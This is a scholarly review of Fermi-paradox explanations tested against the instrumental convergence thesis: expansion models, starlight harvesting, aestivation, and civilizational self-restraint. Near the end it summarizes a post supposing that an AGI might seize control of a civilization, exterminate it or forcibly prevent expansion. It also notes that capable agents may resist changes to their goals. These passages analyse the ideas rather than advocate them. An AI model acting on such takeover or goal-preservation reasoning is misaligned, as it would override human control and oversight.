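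*SIA won't doom you* objects to Grace's argument on the grounds that arguments about the filter depend on time, and we know roughly how old the universe is. A more serious problem is that an expanding civilization could simulate huge numbers of young civilizations like ours. Self-indication would favour a universe full of such simulations, which exists only if some civilization got past the filter. When *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* includes these simulations, self-indication no longer implies that we are doomed. Grace later compared three principles of this kind. Her abstract, quoted in syntheticzero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), reports that all three imply a greater risk of human extinction than people had thought, although the result for self-sampling varies with the parameters.

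Kipping argues that self-indication supports the existence of expanders, because without them it would lead us to expect a crowded universe, and we see no sign of one. He admits that expanders aren't the only possible explanation. Grace's late filter would explain the quiet equally well. Assuming that civilizations and expanders become more common together, he finds that self-indication gives the most weight to a universe that is 63 percent full. Olson and Ord's formulas similarly imply that, whatever *q* is, the occupied share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Someone who accepts self-indication should therefore expect much of the universe to be occupied and most civilizations never to expand.

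Olson and Ord also studied what we could learn from an unsuccessful search. Self-indication divides the probability of each expansion speed by the speed cubed, so even odds between 10 and 90 percent of light speed become 729 to 1 in favor of the slower speed. But slow expanders should be visible. If a survey that would detect 1 percent of the expanders in view finds none, the odds fall to 67 to 1. If it would detect 10 percent, they fall to 7.5 to 1. A perfect survey that found none would restore the even odds. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction our present surveys would have detected. As the previous section explained, the estimate of *q* doesn't change, so an unsuccessful search is evidence about the speed of expansion but not about how many civilizations choose to expand.

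### Are we early, and are expanders fast?

Our early date is less certain than the calculations suggest. In Olson's 2015 model, without any expanders, humanity arrives only slightly before the average, because he counts only planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old and leaves out the hard steps. Hanson and colleagues get their extreme result by counting planets around small, long-lived stars. Those planets may always have one side facing their star, or lose their atmospheres to its flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems matter only if life has to follow the Earth's path, and that they would hardly affect planets covered by oceans. Their reply is reasonable, but nobody has found life on such a planet.

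The hard steps are also strongly disputed, which is partly why Kipping left them out of his model. Hanson and colleagues note that the power would be lower if evolution on Earth included long, unavoidable delays, since these would use up time without being improbable.

The assumption that all expanders travel at the same speed matters less than it seems to. Fast expanders take most of the territory, so a few slow ones hardly change how many expanders it takes to fill the universe. With half the universe taken, we have a 77 percent chance of seeing no expanders if they all travel at 90 percent of light speed. The chance is 70 percent if a tenth of them travel at only 30 percent of light speed, and 32 percent if half of them do.

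Whether occupied space looks different matters much more. If expanders change their galaxies only subtly, or not at all, slow expansion would fit the empty sky as well as fast expansion does. Hanson and colleagues allow for subtle changes, and suggest looking for long circular arcs in the sky where the borders of expanding regions might be. But without visible changes, they can no longer estimate the speed of expansion.

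### What universal expansion would require

Every capable civilization could expand and we could still see an empty sky, but how much of the universe they could hold depends on how fast they expand. Near light speed, they could hold most of it. At a tenth of light speed, if we would have noticed them, they could hold only about 0.3 percent. On Kipping's figures, this would mean that about one expanding civilization arises per 230 million galaxies. Capable civilizations would have to be that rare too if all of them expand.

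Neither case gives us a reason to believe that all civilizations expand. Hanson and colleagues' argument requires only enough expanders to fill the universe in time, whether that means every civilization or one in a million. A confirmed signal from another civilization in the Milky Way would help settle the question, because by their estimates it would suggest more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every one that expands.

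## Whether a resource-maximizing agent would enclose stars

The absence of visible megastructures limits how far expanding agents could have spread only if they visibly change the stars they take. Most searches assume that builders enclose stars to use their light. But an agent that wants as much matter and energy as it can get might have a better source than starlight, or a reason to wait before using any source. Any alternative to enclosing stars must still be consistent with the fact that the stars we see radiate energy into empty space, where it can't be recovered.

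### Starlight against the matter in stars

The Sun radiates about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years, which by E = mc² is equivalent to 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms, or about 0.07 percent of its mass. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, take a star's lifetime output to be proportional to its mass, so the share is similar for other stars. Fusion therefore leaves nearly all of a star's mass-energy in its matter.

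A spinning black hole could release much more of a star's mass-energy than starlight does, because matter heats up and radiates as it spirals in. At the 40 percent yield that Wright and colleagues assumed, the Sun's matter would provide about 590 times as much energy as the Sun will radiate over its lifetime.

Having a better energy source is a weak reason for a resource-maximizing agent to ignore starlight. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that shining stars waste little from the point of view of a civilization that can turn mass into energy. If they wasted a lot, such a civilization should put them out or surround them with Dyson shells, and astronomers would have noticed either on a large scale. But a maximizer would compare the lost light with the effort of collecting it, regardless of its other supplies. The Sun's lifetime output is equivalent to about 4,000 times the mass of Mercury,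 the planet that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed turning into collectors. Even if storing the light wasted 99 percent of it, the agent would end up with 40 times as much energy as it could get by converting all of Mercury to energy.

Taking stars apart would be visible too. Lifting the Sun's matter into space would take about 30 million years of the Sun's output. The star's own light is the handiest source of that energy, so the work would probably begin with a swarm of collectors. Lacki (2018) points out in *Sunscreen* that bright stars suit this best because they give off the most power for their mass. He suggests that in a galaxy where the practice was common, most of the brighter stars might be surrounded by glowing gas, as dying stars are. A galaxy that had lost all its stars in this way would be far too faint for its mass, which is the effect Annis looked for in 1999.

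Black holes would not hide an agent that used the energy right away, either. If it used up the Sun's matter over ten billion years at a 40 percent yield, it would have to give off heat 590 times as fast as the Sun does. To remain hard to see, it would have to store the matter for later use.

### Small, cold computers

One reason to put it off is that computers get more out of each joule when their surroundings are colder. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

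E = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 K the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 K, the present temperature of empty space, it is about 110 times smaller. A reversible computer avoids most erasure by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running every step backwards. It still has to pay for blank memory, and for clearing out errors caused by heat and quantum effects.

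An agent that cared mainly about computing might therefore choose a small machine in deep space over a warm swarm of machines around a star. Sandberg and colleagues note that almost any number of civilizations could hide in the outskirts of a galaxy if they used very little energy. A deep-space computer using 10 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, could run at 5 K with a radiator the size of the Earth. None of the surveys would detect it.

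A small computer at about 5 K, running on about 10¹⁰ W, would erase at most about 2 × 10³² bits a second. A 300 K swarm around the Sun could erase about 10⁴⁷. The small computer erases 60 times as many bits per joule, but it has about 4 × 10¹⁶ times less power. It would suit an agent with a limited amount of computation to do. A maximizer would want both low temperatures and starlight, as in the galaxy-wide dust screens that Lacki proposed in 2016, which the Planck satellite could have detected.

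Distance might also limit the size of computers. *Extragalactic SETI* (2015), which reports a search for galaxies fainter than their rotation speeds predict, suggests that if Dyson spheres power supercomputers, the long signal delays between them may eventually make it unattractive to build more. How much delay matters depends on the task. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish goals that separate machines can pursue independently, such as creating happy minds, from goals that require every part of a civilization to be up to date before the next step. Delay hardly matters for the first kind, but it limits how many stars are worth linking for the second. Even then, it is no reason to leave the home star uncovered.

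### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg and colleagues extended the temperature argument to the far future. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years, it should reach a minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by the faint radiation that physicists expect from the horizon of an expanding universe. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By their estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more computation than that of the whole observable universe could today.

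They propose that early civilizations spread out, secured their territory and shut down until the universe was cold enough. They call this "aestivation", the summer equivalent of hibernation. As an explanation of the silence, it needs the following assumptions to hold:

- some civilizations matured long before ours;
- they could take control of large volumes of space;
- they were well enough coordinated that no faction started early;
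- they could defend their territory against other civilizations;
- at least some of them chose to sleep;
- a sleeping civilization leaves the sky looking natural.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that dormant civilizations would leave machines behind to stop newcomers from wasting resources, for instance by forbidding self-copying probes. One early sleeper could then keep a whole region quiet, even if later civilizations stayed awake. This explains the absence of megastructures better than assuming that every civilization chooses to sleep, but it implies that we live in a sleeper's territory and that its machines let young species evolve.

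The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit, and the table compares it with two more modest cases from the same paper. The gains in those two rows come from dividing today's cosmic background temperature of 2.7 K by the temperature the agent could reach.

| What sets the working temperature | Temperature | Gain over computing today |
|---|---|---|
| The final temperature of the universe | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10³⁰ |
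| Quantum errors, which further cooling does not reduce | 10⁻⁸ K | about 270 million |
| Using up a supercluster's matter within 10³³ years, in case protons decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | about 360,000 |

Even the smallest gain would give a patient enough agent a strong reason to wait. But in the best case, a gain of 10³⁰ after 1.4 trillion years, an agent that discounted the future by more than about five billionths of a percent a year would rather compute now. An equally small yearly risk of losing everything while dormant would have the same effect. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a mature civilization would face little risk, and that minds running as software could pause and experience no wait.

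The more serious difficulty is what happens to the resources in the meantime. Sandberg and colleagues went through the ways in which a sleeping civilization would lose matter, and asked whether preventing the losses would be visible:

- Very heavy stars collapse into black holes, which lock away about 2.5 percent of the matter that goes into making stars. Seeding gas clouds with dust could stop such stars from forming, but the galaxy would have noticeably few blue-white stars.
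- Colliding galaxies throw gas, stars and dark matter into intergalactic space. Steering one galaxy out of the way over a billion years would give off as much power as 500 trillion Suns.
- Cosmic expansion carries other galaxies out of reach forever. Bringing them home first could multiply a supercluster's mass about 2,700 times, but would burn more than 90 percent of the reachable matter as fuel, in plain view.

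Nobody has seen anything like the last two. Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers near us either care little about resources beyond their own galaxy or supercluster, or have spread widely without wanting to keep their territory together. Their analysis thus rules out the most acquisitive sleepers in the region astronomers have surveyed. Any remaining sleepers are also letting starlight escape, though a joule of starlight saved for later would gain as much value as a joule from any other source. A good maximizer would do this only if it had energy to spare but was short of building material, or if keeping collectors running for a trillion years took more resources than the starlight was worth.

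### Why waiting may gain nothing

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that a civilization has no reason to wait. They say that erasing bits uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. Waiting seems to help under Landauer's formula only because Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must dump its heat into the background radiation.

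An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power a machine that clears a computer's memory and pushes the disorder into the colder body. This works until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far apart their temperatures were at the start, and no heat escapes into space. The agent still has all the energy, now stored in lukewarm matter, and can use it in a trillion years, when the sky is colder. It can therefore compute today without losing the benefit of waiting.

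The universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting benefits a civilization only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought that matter to equilibrium. Even then, when the sky is colder than its matter, it could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use that as a new cold body. The container needs walls, so the cooling sky is another reason to seize matter, even matter with no other use. They warn that their model leaves out the growing volume of the universe, and that a limited supply of background photons could undermine both sides of the argument.

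This reply seems right about the universe as it is now, and it makes the visible stars harder to explain. A star sends light from a surface at thousands of kelvin into a sky at 2.7 K, which destroys negentropy permanently. A maximizer that followed Bennett and colleagues' reasoning would want to stop that early. It could take the star apart and store the matter, or it could catch the light and release the waste heat at the lowest temperature it could manage, since a swarm of collectors that trapped the heat would soon melt. Stored stars would give off no infrared glow, so heat surveys would miss them, and only searches for galaxies with missing light would have a chance of finding them.

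Bennett and colleagues end by speculating that dark matter might be matter that a powerful civilization has put into storage, and that such a civilization might leave a few stars shining as a public art project. The tone is playful, but reconciling an active maximizer with an ordinary-looking sky requires a story of this kind.

### Enclosing only the dim stars

An agent might instead enclose the stars that are easiest to enclose. Spheres around bright stars need more material, so builders with a limited supply might cover only stars below some brightness. Lacki modeled this case in *Sunscreen* by simulating galaxies with different histories of star formation and removing the light of the covered stars.

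| Builders enclose every star fainter than | Share of the galaxy's starlight that still escapes |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 80–99.9% |
| 10 Suns | 64–99.7% |
| 100 Suns | 41–98% |
| 1,000 Suns | 16–92% |

Galaxies that no longer form stars are at the low end of each range, because they lack the bright young stars whose light would mask the loss. When the limit is no brighter than the Sun, colours hardly change. With higher limits, red galaxies become redder and blue galaxies bluer in visible light. The bluest would have the colours of quasars (very bright galactic nuclei), but would be faint and spread out. Lacki thinks surveys of billions of galaxies could find such unusual galaxies, and the test works whatever form the waste heat takes. An unusual history of star formation could produce the same pattern, though for limits of 10 to 1,000 times the Sun's brightness that history would have to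 be contrived.

A civilization that enclosed only Sun-like stars could also escape the heat searches. In a galaxy full of young stars, it might capture only 0.1 percent of the light, well below what any survey can detect. In a galaxy with no young stars, it could capture up to 20 percent, and Curtis and colleagues' method would probably detect swarms capturing that much if they were at about 300 K.

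Builders might also prefer dim stars because they last. Amiri suggests that civilizations planning for the long term could settle around red dwarfs, which shine steadily for a very long time, or around white dwarfs, the slowly cooling remains of stars like the Sun. A maximizer, however, would have reason to enclose bright stars first, because they radiate their energy away sooner. By Sandberg and colleagues' rule that lifetime output is proportional to mass, a red dwarf with a fifth of the Sun's mass and a thousandth of its brightness would take two trillion years to radiate its supply, while a star like Vega, with twice the Sun's mass and about 50 times its brightness, would take 400 million years.

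Only a shortage of material would make a maximizer stop at the dim stars, and a machine that could use thin collectors instead of warm habitats would be much less likely to run short.

### Swarms that grind themselves to dust

Perhaps many agents did enclose stars and we have arrived too late to see the results. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long a swarm would last if nobody looked after it. Its members have to orbit at every angle to catch all the light, so their paths cross at high speed. For randomly arranged orbits in a thick shell, the average time before a member hits another is roughly

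*t* ≈ orbital period / (2π × covering fraction)

A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun has a collision time of about two months. Each collision throws out fragments that destroy more members, and in Lacki's model this cascade reduces the swarm to fragments in a little over two days. A sparser swarm lasts longer, but *Dust to Dust* (2026) still estimates a collision time of only about a million years for a sparse set of planet-sized objects placed around a Sun-like star so that their shadows attract attention.

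Careful builders would arrange the orbits so that none crossed, but Lacki finds that Jupiter would undo this within a few hundred thousand years. Its gravity gradually stretches steeply tilted orbits into long ellipses closer to Jupiter's own plane, where they cross neighbouring orbits. A heavy swarm would also disturb its own orbits. One with a layer equivalent to a metre of water, or 47 Earth masses, would do so in about 7,000 years. Close companion stars can wreck a swarm just as fast.

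This could considerably weaken the evidence from galaxies. Lacki points out that unattended swarms would last a few million years, about as long as an expanding civilization might take to cross a galaxy. The first swarms might fail before the last ones were built, leaving only a thin front of infrared light moving outward. Even if every galaxy that a civilization filled glowed for 10 million of the last 10 billion years, Wright and colleagues' limit of 3 full galaxies in 100,000 today would allow about 3 in 100 to have been full at some time. If only a thin front ever glowed, their survey would provide almost no evidence about past expansion, because it looked for galaxies with most of their light captured.

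But all of this applies to swarms that nobody maintains. Lacki calculates that in a system like ours, gentle pushes from reflected sunlight could probably keep members on course. Members that nearly collide could grab each other with tethers and swing apart. The builders could also remove the planets that cause the trouble. Dismantling the Earth would take a few days of the Sun's energy output, and ejecting Jupiter from the system would take a few decades' worth. A maximizer would want the planets for material anyway. Lacki notes that if the swarms then failed, no planets would be left where life could start again.

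Collisions can therefore explain the absence of visible megastructures only if the builders died out or lost interest, and the convergence thesis predicts that capable agents will resist both. Swarms that survive without care may last longest in places that searches have neglected. Lacki expects them around small single stars without giant planets. He thinks a swarm is least likely to be found at distances comfortable for living things, among other places, because giant planets often disturb orbits there. He therefore suggests looking for swarms hotter or colder than the 300 K that many searches favour. Artificial dust spread through a galaxy could also outlast these swarms, because objects in a galaxy take about a hundred million years to complete an orbit.

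### Probes that leave the light alone

In the last alternative, agents spread everywhere and use almost no resources. Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers civilizations whose AI systems can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little help from living beings. Such a civilization could send small probes as observatories, archives and seed factories. A 10-kilogram probe at a hundredth of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, less than humanity used in three seconds in 2015. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would reach every star within 100 light-years. If each probe then built two or three more, their number would reach between a million and a billion within a few million years.

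Ivliev's case for sending them is that they serve as backups. Let *V* be the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, *p* the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys it if it has no backups elsewhere, and *c* what the backups require, as a share of its energy budget. Backups are then worthwhile if

*pV* > *c*

Because *c* is so small, almost any risk is enough. Ivliev expects the probes to hibernate for long periods, limit their copying and leave planets with life alone, which would make them hard to see from a distance.

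This inequality gives a civilization a reason to send some probes but no reason to stop there. A thousandth backup adds little safety, so an agent interested only in backups would have no use for a thousand swarms, but an agent that wanted energy would. A factory that can build probes out of an asteroid can probably build solar collectors too, and near a star those quickly collect more energy than it took to make them. Quiet expansion results from a modest goal, such as making backups, and leaves practically all the starlight unused.

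Explaining the silence by quiet expansion alone would be another case of the monocultural fallacy, since a single civilization whose machines collected starlight could be visible. Ivliev does not rely on quietness alone, arguing that if old civilizations of this kind had arisen within reach of us, even their quiet probes should have reached the Solar System by now, and nobody has found any. Ivliev prefers the explanation that no such civilizations arose, which is a version of the Great Filter.

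### What a maximizer could choose

The table sorts the options by how much starlight they leave unused, and by what astronomers could look for.

| Option | Starlight left unused | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Store the matter of stars | None, once the stars are gone | Galaxies too faint for their mass |
| Run small, cold computers | Nearly all | Almost nothing |
| Sleep until the universe cools | All of it, during the wait | Signs of matter being saved, such as missing heavy stars |
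| Enclose only stars fainter than the Sun | 80–99.9% | Weak infrared light from old galaxies |
| Abandon the swarms | All of it, once they collapse | A thin infrared front, or dust |
| Send quiet probes | Nearly all | Small artifacts in the Solar System |

Only the first option gives a maximizer everything it wants, and it changes the signature without removing it. Sleep comes closest to reconciling a maximizer with the absence of visible megastructures, but only if Bennett and colleagues are wrong about waiting and starlight is not worth collecting in the meantime. The other quiet options apply to agents that are short of material, want only a little, or have died.

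Bostrom formally claims only that many agents would have reason to seek resources, not that they would maximize them. An agent that built a network of backup probes would fit this claim while capturing almost no starlight. The unaltered stars are therefore evidence mainly against the existence of agents that want resources without limit and have had time to pursue them, and much weaker evidence against agents that gather what they need and stop.

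## Slow growth and self-restraint

Several writers think that capable civilizations exist but stay small, either because they choose to stop growing or because growth destroys those that don't stop. A civilization would be a direct counterexample to the convergence thesis if it could have enclosed its star and had millions of years to do it but never wanted to, though not if it tried and failed.

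### How soon growth would show

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, so our energy use could multiply 20 trillion times before it matched the Sun's output. At 1 percent a year, that would take

ln(2 × 10¹³) / ln(1.01) ≈ 3,100 years

The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates. Its third column shows when a civilization would be using 1 percent of its star's output, about the share captured by the smallest swarms modelled in searches of nearby stars.

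| Growth per year | All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1% of the Sun's output | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 460 years | 1,300 years | 1,500 years |
| 1% | 900 years | 2,600 years | 3,100 years |
| 0.1% | 9,100 years | 26,000 years | 31,000 years |
| 0.01% | 90,000 years | 260,000 years | 310,000 years |

Even 310,000 years is short compared with the age a civilization could have reached by now. If one started at our level of power use and has lasted a million years without exceeding its star's output, its power use has grown by an average of less than 0.003 percent a year. So any old civilization has either almost stopped growing or is using enough power to be visible.

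Growth in energy use does not follow a smooth curve. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) finds that six decades of energy data diverge substantially from Kardashev's 1 percent a year. Wright and colleagues put the recent rate higher, since humanity's energy supply had doubled in 30 years. At that pace, it would take about 400 years to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and if the energy came from sources other than the Sun, the heat would warm the planet by about 50 degrees. *Sustainability* (2007) sets a stricter limit of 127 terawatts, about six times present use, which growth of 2 percent a year would reach within a century. It concludes that a civilization must stop growing after a few hundred years at most. That conclusion is reasonable for energy used on a planet's surface, but collectors in orbit send their heat straight into space, so a civilization with industry there could keep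 growing for another thousand years or more.

### The Sustainability Solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the lack of visible alien civilizations rules out only those that grow fast.

1. The usual inference from the silence assumes that a spacefaring civilization would grow exponentially, or nearly so, until it filled the Galaxy.
2. The evidence for this is how humans spread over the Earth.
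3. Human populations that grow exponentially often do so in ways that cannot last, and perhaps always do. Other human populations do not grow exponentially at all.
4. If other civilizations face similar limits, the fast-growing ones have slowed down or collapsed.
5. So the silence tells us that no fast-growing civilization fills the Galaxy today, and slow-growing or collapsed ones may still exist.

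They cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as an intelligent people whose population grew slowly. On Easter Island, their example of collapse, exhausted resources probably contributed to a large fall in population. They also cite a forecast that the world's population will peak at around 9 billion in about 2075. They acknowledge that the limit to growth may lie beyond a single planet, perhaps at the scale of a solar system, and that exponential growth might be sustainable even if nobody has sustained it.

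The human cases are weaker support than they look. The !Kung San did not fill the Earth, but other humans did, and the collapse on Easter Island did not stop people from spreading elsewhere. If the Galaxy were like the Earth, we would expect it to be settled except for a few quiet places.

The argument also confuses the end of exponential growth with the end of expansion. If a civilization's stars fill a sphere and it needs *g* percent more of them every year, the sphere's radius has to grow by *g*/3 percent a year. This becomes impossible once the edge would have to move faster than the ships. With growth of 1 percent a year, that happens at a radius of 30 light-years for ships travelling at a tenth of light speed, after the civilization has taken a few hundred stars, and at 300 light-years for ships travelling at light speed. McInnes called this barrier the "light cage" in 2002 and, according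 to Wright and colleagues, expected a civilization that reached it either to collapse or to bring its growth under control. Wright and colleagues see no reason why reaching it should cause a permanent collapse or stop colony ships. The civilization could keep expanding at the speed of its ships, with its number of stars growing as the cube of time, as the settlers did in the simulations of how fast a galaxy fills.

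Settlement does not require scarcity. Wright and colleagues point out that Europe's colonies in the Americas and Australia began with small groups who left for social and political reasons once ships could make the crossing. They add that sustainability would speed up the settlement of the Galaxy, because colonies that last longer launch more ships.

Sustainability is a better explanation for why settled galaxies might look natural. In all ten scenarios for humanity's future in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), humanity uses less energy than the maximum starlight available in the region it occupies. If a civilization around every Sun-like star in a galaxy captured 0.3 percent of its star's light, the galaxy would be about at the typical limit that Curtis and colleagues set for quiet galaxies. Each of those civilizations could still use 60 billion times as much energy as we do.

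*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) suggests that humanity's energy use could level off well below the total sunlight reaching the Earth, so aliens "may not be compelled to expand for reasons of subsistence". This answers Dyson's argument from population growth, but not Bostrom's, which doesn't depend on need.

### Burnout or awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a reason why growth should fail everywhere. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wealth, patents, crime and disease grow faster than population. The usual exponent, written β, is about 1.2, so a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much of them. If a population's growth also depends on its size in this way, then, leaving out upkeep,

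d*N*/d*t* ∝ *N*^β

When β is 1, the formula gives exponential growth. When β is more than 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which Wong and Bartlett call a singularity. A real city would run out of resources first, unless a major innovation reset its growth. Each reset only postpones the next crisis, and the time between crises shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*^(β−1).

Wong and Bartlett think the internet may be turning the world into one global city with a β above 1, and that the same would happen to other civilizations. Crises would eventually arrive faster than a civilization could innovate, and it would collapse, which they call "burnout". A civilization that foresaw this in time could choose stability over growth, which they call "homeostatic awakening". Awakened civilizations would last much longer, but would no longer want to expand across space.

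By their own formula, the need for innovation rises slowly as a population grows. At a β of 1.2, a population 1,000 times larger needs innovations only about four times as often. They concede that for any β between 1 and 2 a civilization could in principle go on forever if it met every crisis, so they rely on an eventual accident or missed reset. Only a β above 2, which they think might arise if communication between machines came to dominate, would set a definite end date.

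Wong and Bartlett's evidence that civilizations can choose to stop growing is also thin. They describe three "mini-awakenings": the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the cut in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. In each case, people curbed one harmful thing while their total energy use continued to rise. They also mention Bhutan, which aims to maximize "Gross National Happiness", but admit that it may be a special case and is in little danger of burnout.

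Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern found in cities need not hold for whole civilizations. Even among cities it varies: the exponent for crime averages 0.87 in India but exceeds 1 in the United States. They also argue that the fallen cities Wong and Bartlett cite, such as Angkor and Babylon, were local failures whose resources passed to successors. The Eastern Roman Empire, for example, grew stronger after the Western one fell. They claim only that some civilizations would have a real chance of continued growth, not that it is likely. Even so, burnout can't explain the silence unless civilizations are very rare.

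### Technology that levels off

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) prefers the least dramatic explanation, which he calls "radical mundanity". He supposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, whose technology stopped advancing at a level not far above ours. They would have neither the means nor a motive to build Dyson spheres.

Corbet sees signs that technology is levelling off in studies that find new papers and patents less disruptive than older ones, in the slowing of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and in energy use per person in the United States, which has fallen since 1979. These trends cover a few decades in one civilization, and the world's total energy supply kept growing throughout. A Dyson swarm also doesn't require a discovery as large as electricity. Its parts are solar collectors,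 and the hard part is building machines that can make more of them without help. Corbet's argument holds only if automation stops short of that. The limit would then probably apply to every civilization, as he says, because it would come from the physical world rather than from culture.

He accepts that even current technology might reach the nearest stars, so he needs a different explanation for why nobody fills the Galaxy with probes. He suggests that explorers would grow bored after meeting perhaps 100 civilizations much like their own, and would still fear what their self-copying probes might become. In his model, probes that spread at a thousandth of light speed meet 100 civilizations within about two million years and 1,800 light-years. By then they have covered roughly 0.1 percent of the Galaxy.

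Civilizations that explored for a while and then got bored would still have sent probes our way, though. If each of 100,000 civilizations explored 0.1 percent of the Galaxy, the average star would lie inside the territory of 100 of them. Corbet says that finding an alien artifact in the Solar System would disprove his hypothesis, yet his model suggests that probes should have passed through. He can avoid this problem only if most civilizations hear each other's radio leakage first and never send probes. He says the need for every civilization to hold back may be the "weakest link" in his argument. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of exploring anyway, we would expect ten to do so.

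### One exception is enough

Hart made this objection to all such explanations in 1975. He imagined that the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC. Their descendants might have become interested a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. Even if the Vegans never changed, their indifference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

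Wright and colleagues add that the same applies within a species. Once colonies are so far apart that a message takes a lifetime to arrive, nobody can hold them to one policy. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, similarly argue that a single alien population could be as divided in its ethics and technology as ours is. Two of the three also proposed or later defended the Sustainability Solution, which makes the concession more telling.

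For a civilization to have an even chance of refraining from expansion for a billion years, the risk that some faction breaks away must stay below about one in 1.4 million per thousand years. For an even chance that 100 such civilizations all refrain, the risk for each must stay below about one in 140 million per thousand years.

Those figures hold only if the risk never falls. But an agent that protects its goals from change, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to do, would keep modest goals if it began with them. The convergence thesis therefore weakens the part of Hart's objection that depends on time, but not the part about Procyon and Sirius.

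One reply is that there may be too few civilizations for an exception to self-restraint to be likely. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) accepts that two or three civilizations in a galaxy could all have destroyed themselves or decided against colonizing, but finds this much less plausible for dozens. It also estimates that, with an average of one civilization per galaxy, perhaps 150 civilizations across many galaxies would have had time to colonize the Earth a billion years ago. If each had a 90 percent chance of staying at home, the chance that all 150 did would be about one in seven million. If each had a 99 percent chance, it would be 22 percent. So the reply works only if civilizations are rare or restraint is nearly universal, and Wright and colleagues note that assuming civilizations are rare amounts to accepting Hart's conclusion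 that intelligent life is rare.

Another reply is that selection favours civilizations that last over those that spread. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) revisits the catastrophes that Sebastian von Hoerner forecast in 1975 and finds that slower growth has since eliminated or delayed them. It favours the view that the only advanced civilizations left are those that prevented growth that would have destroyed them. Wong and Bartlett likewise cite the idea that life can persist in ways other than copying itself.

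But spreading is a good way to persist, since colonies protect a species from disasters at home. A rare expander can also end up with most of the inhabited stars. If one civilization in 1,000 spreads to a million stars and the rest stay at home, the expander holds 99.9 percent of inhabited stars.

Selection would favour staying small only if the means of spreading were usually fatal. *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (Berezin, 2019) makes a similar claim, that any technology able to leave a noticeable mark on the scale of a star can, and inevitably will, be used to cripple the civilization that has it. The danger is plausible, but the argument depends on its being inevitable. A civilization can also launch colony ships long before it can enclose a star, and after that a disaster at home would no longer end it.

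### A ruler that forbids expansion

Restraint would be more reliable if a single power enforced it. A 2026 post, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, argues that either humanity is first or some "universal forcing function" keeps civilizations like ours from leaving a large mark on the cosmos. It suggests this could be artificial general intelligence (AGI) strong enough to impose an outcome on a whole civilization. Such a system could persuade everyone to stay small, wipe them out and then stay small itself, or forcibly prevent expansion. The post argues that force is the most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everybody forever.

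This explanation deals well with factions and changes of heart, since one ruler with stable goals could outlast both, but it doesn't account for other civilizations. Each would need its own ruler, and nearly all of these rulers would have to oppose expansion. A ruler strong enough to keep every faction at home could also organize an expansion, and Bostrom's argument gives it reasons to do so. The post suggests that rulers might come to see open-ended expansion as dangerous, immoral, destabilizing or likely to corrupt their values. Fear of instability is the most convincing shared reason, because any ruler that values control has cause to worry about colonies it can't supervise.

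Enforcement would also have to be nearly perfect. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that a self-copying machine might weigh as little as 30 grams, so a ruler would have to watch everything that could launch an object that small. If one escaped, the ruler would have to send something after it, and would then have its own agents at other stars.

### Which explanations contradict the thesis

The reason a civilization stays small matters more for the convergence thesis than the fact that it does.

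| Why it stays small | Proposals | Bearing on the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| It can't grow further | Burnout, Berezin's self-destruction, Corbet's limit on technology | No conflict, because the thesis is about capable agents |
| It doesn't want more | Awakening, slow growth by preference, bored explorers | Contradicts the thesis if such civilizations are capable and typical |
| It fears what expansion would do to it | Worry about its own probes or colonies | Fits, because self-preservation outweighs the wish for resources |
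| Someone prevents it | A dominant AGI or government | Fits for those held back, and depends on the ruler's motives |

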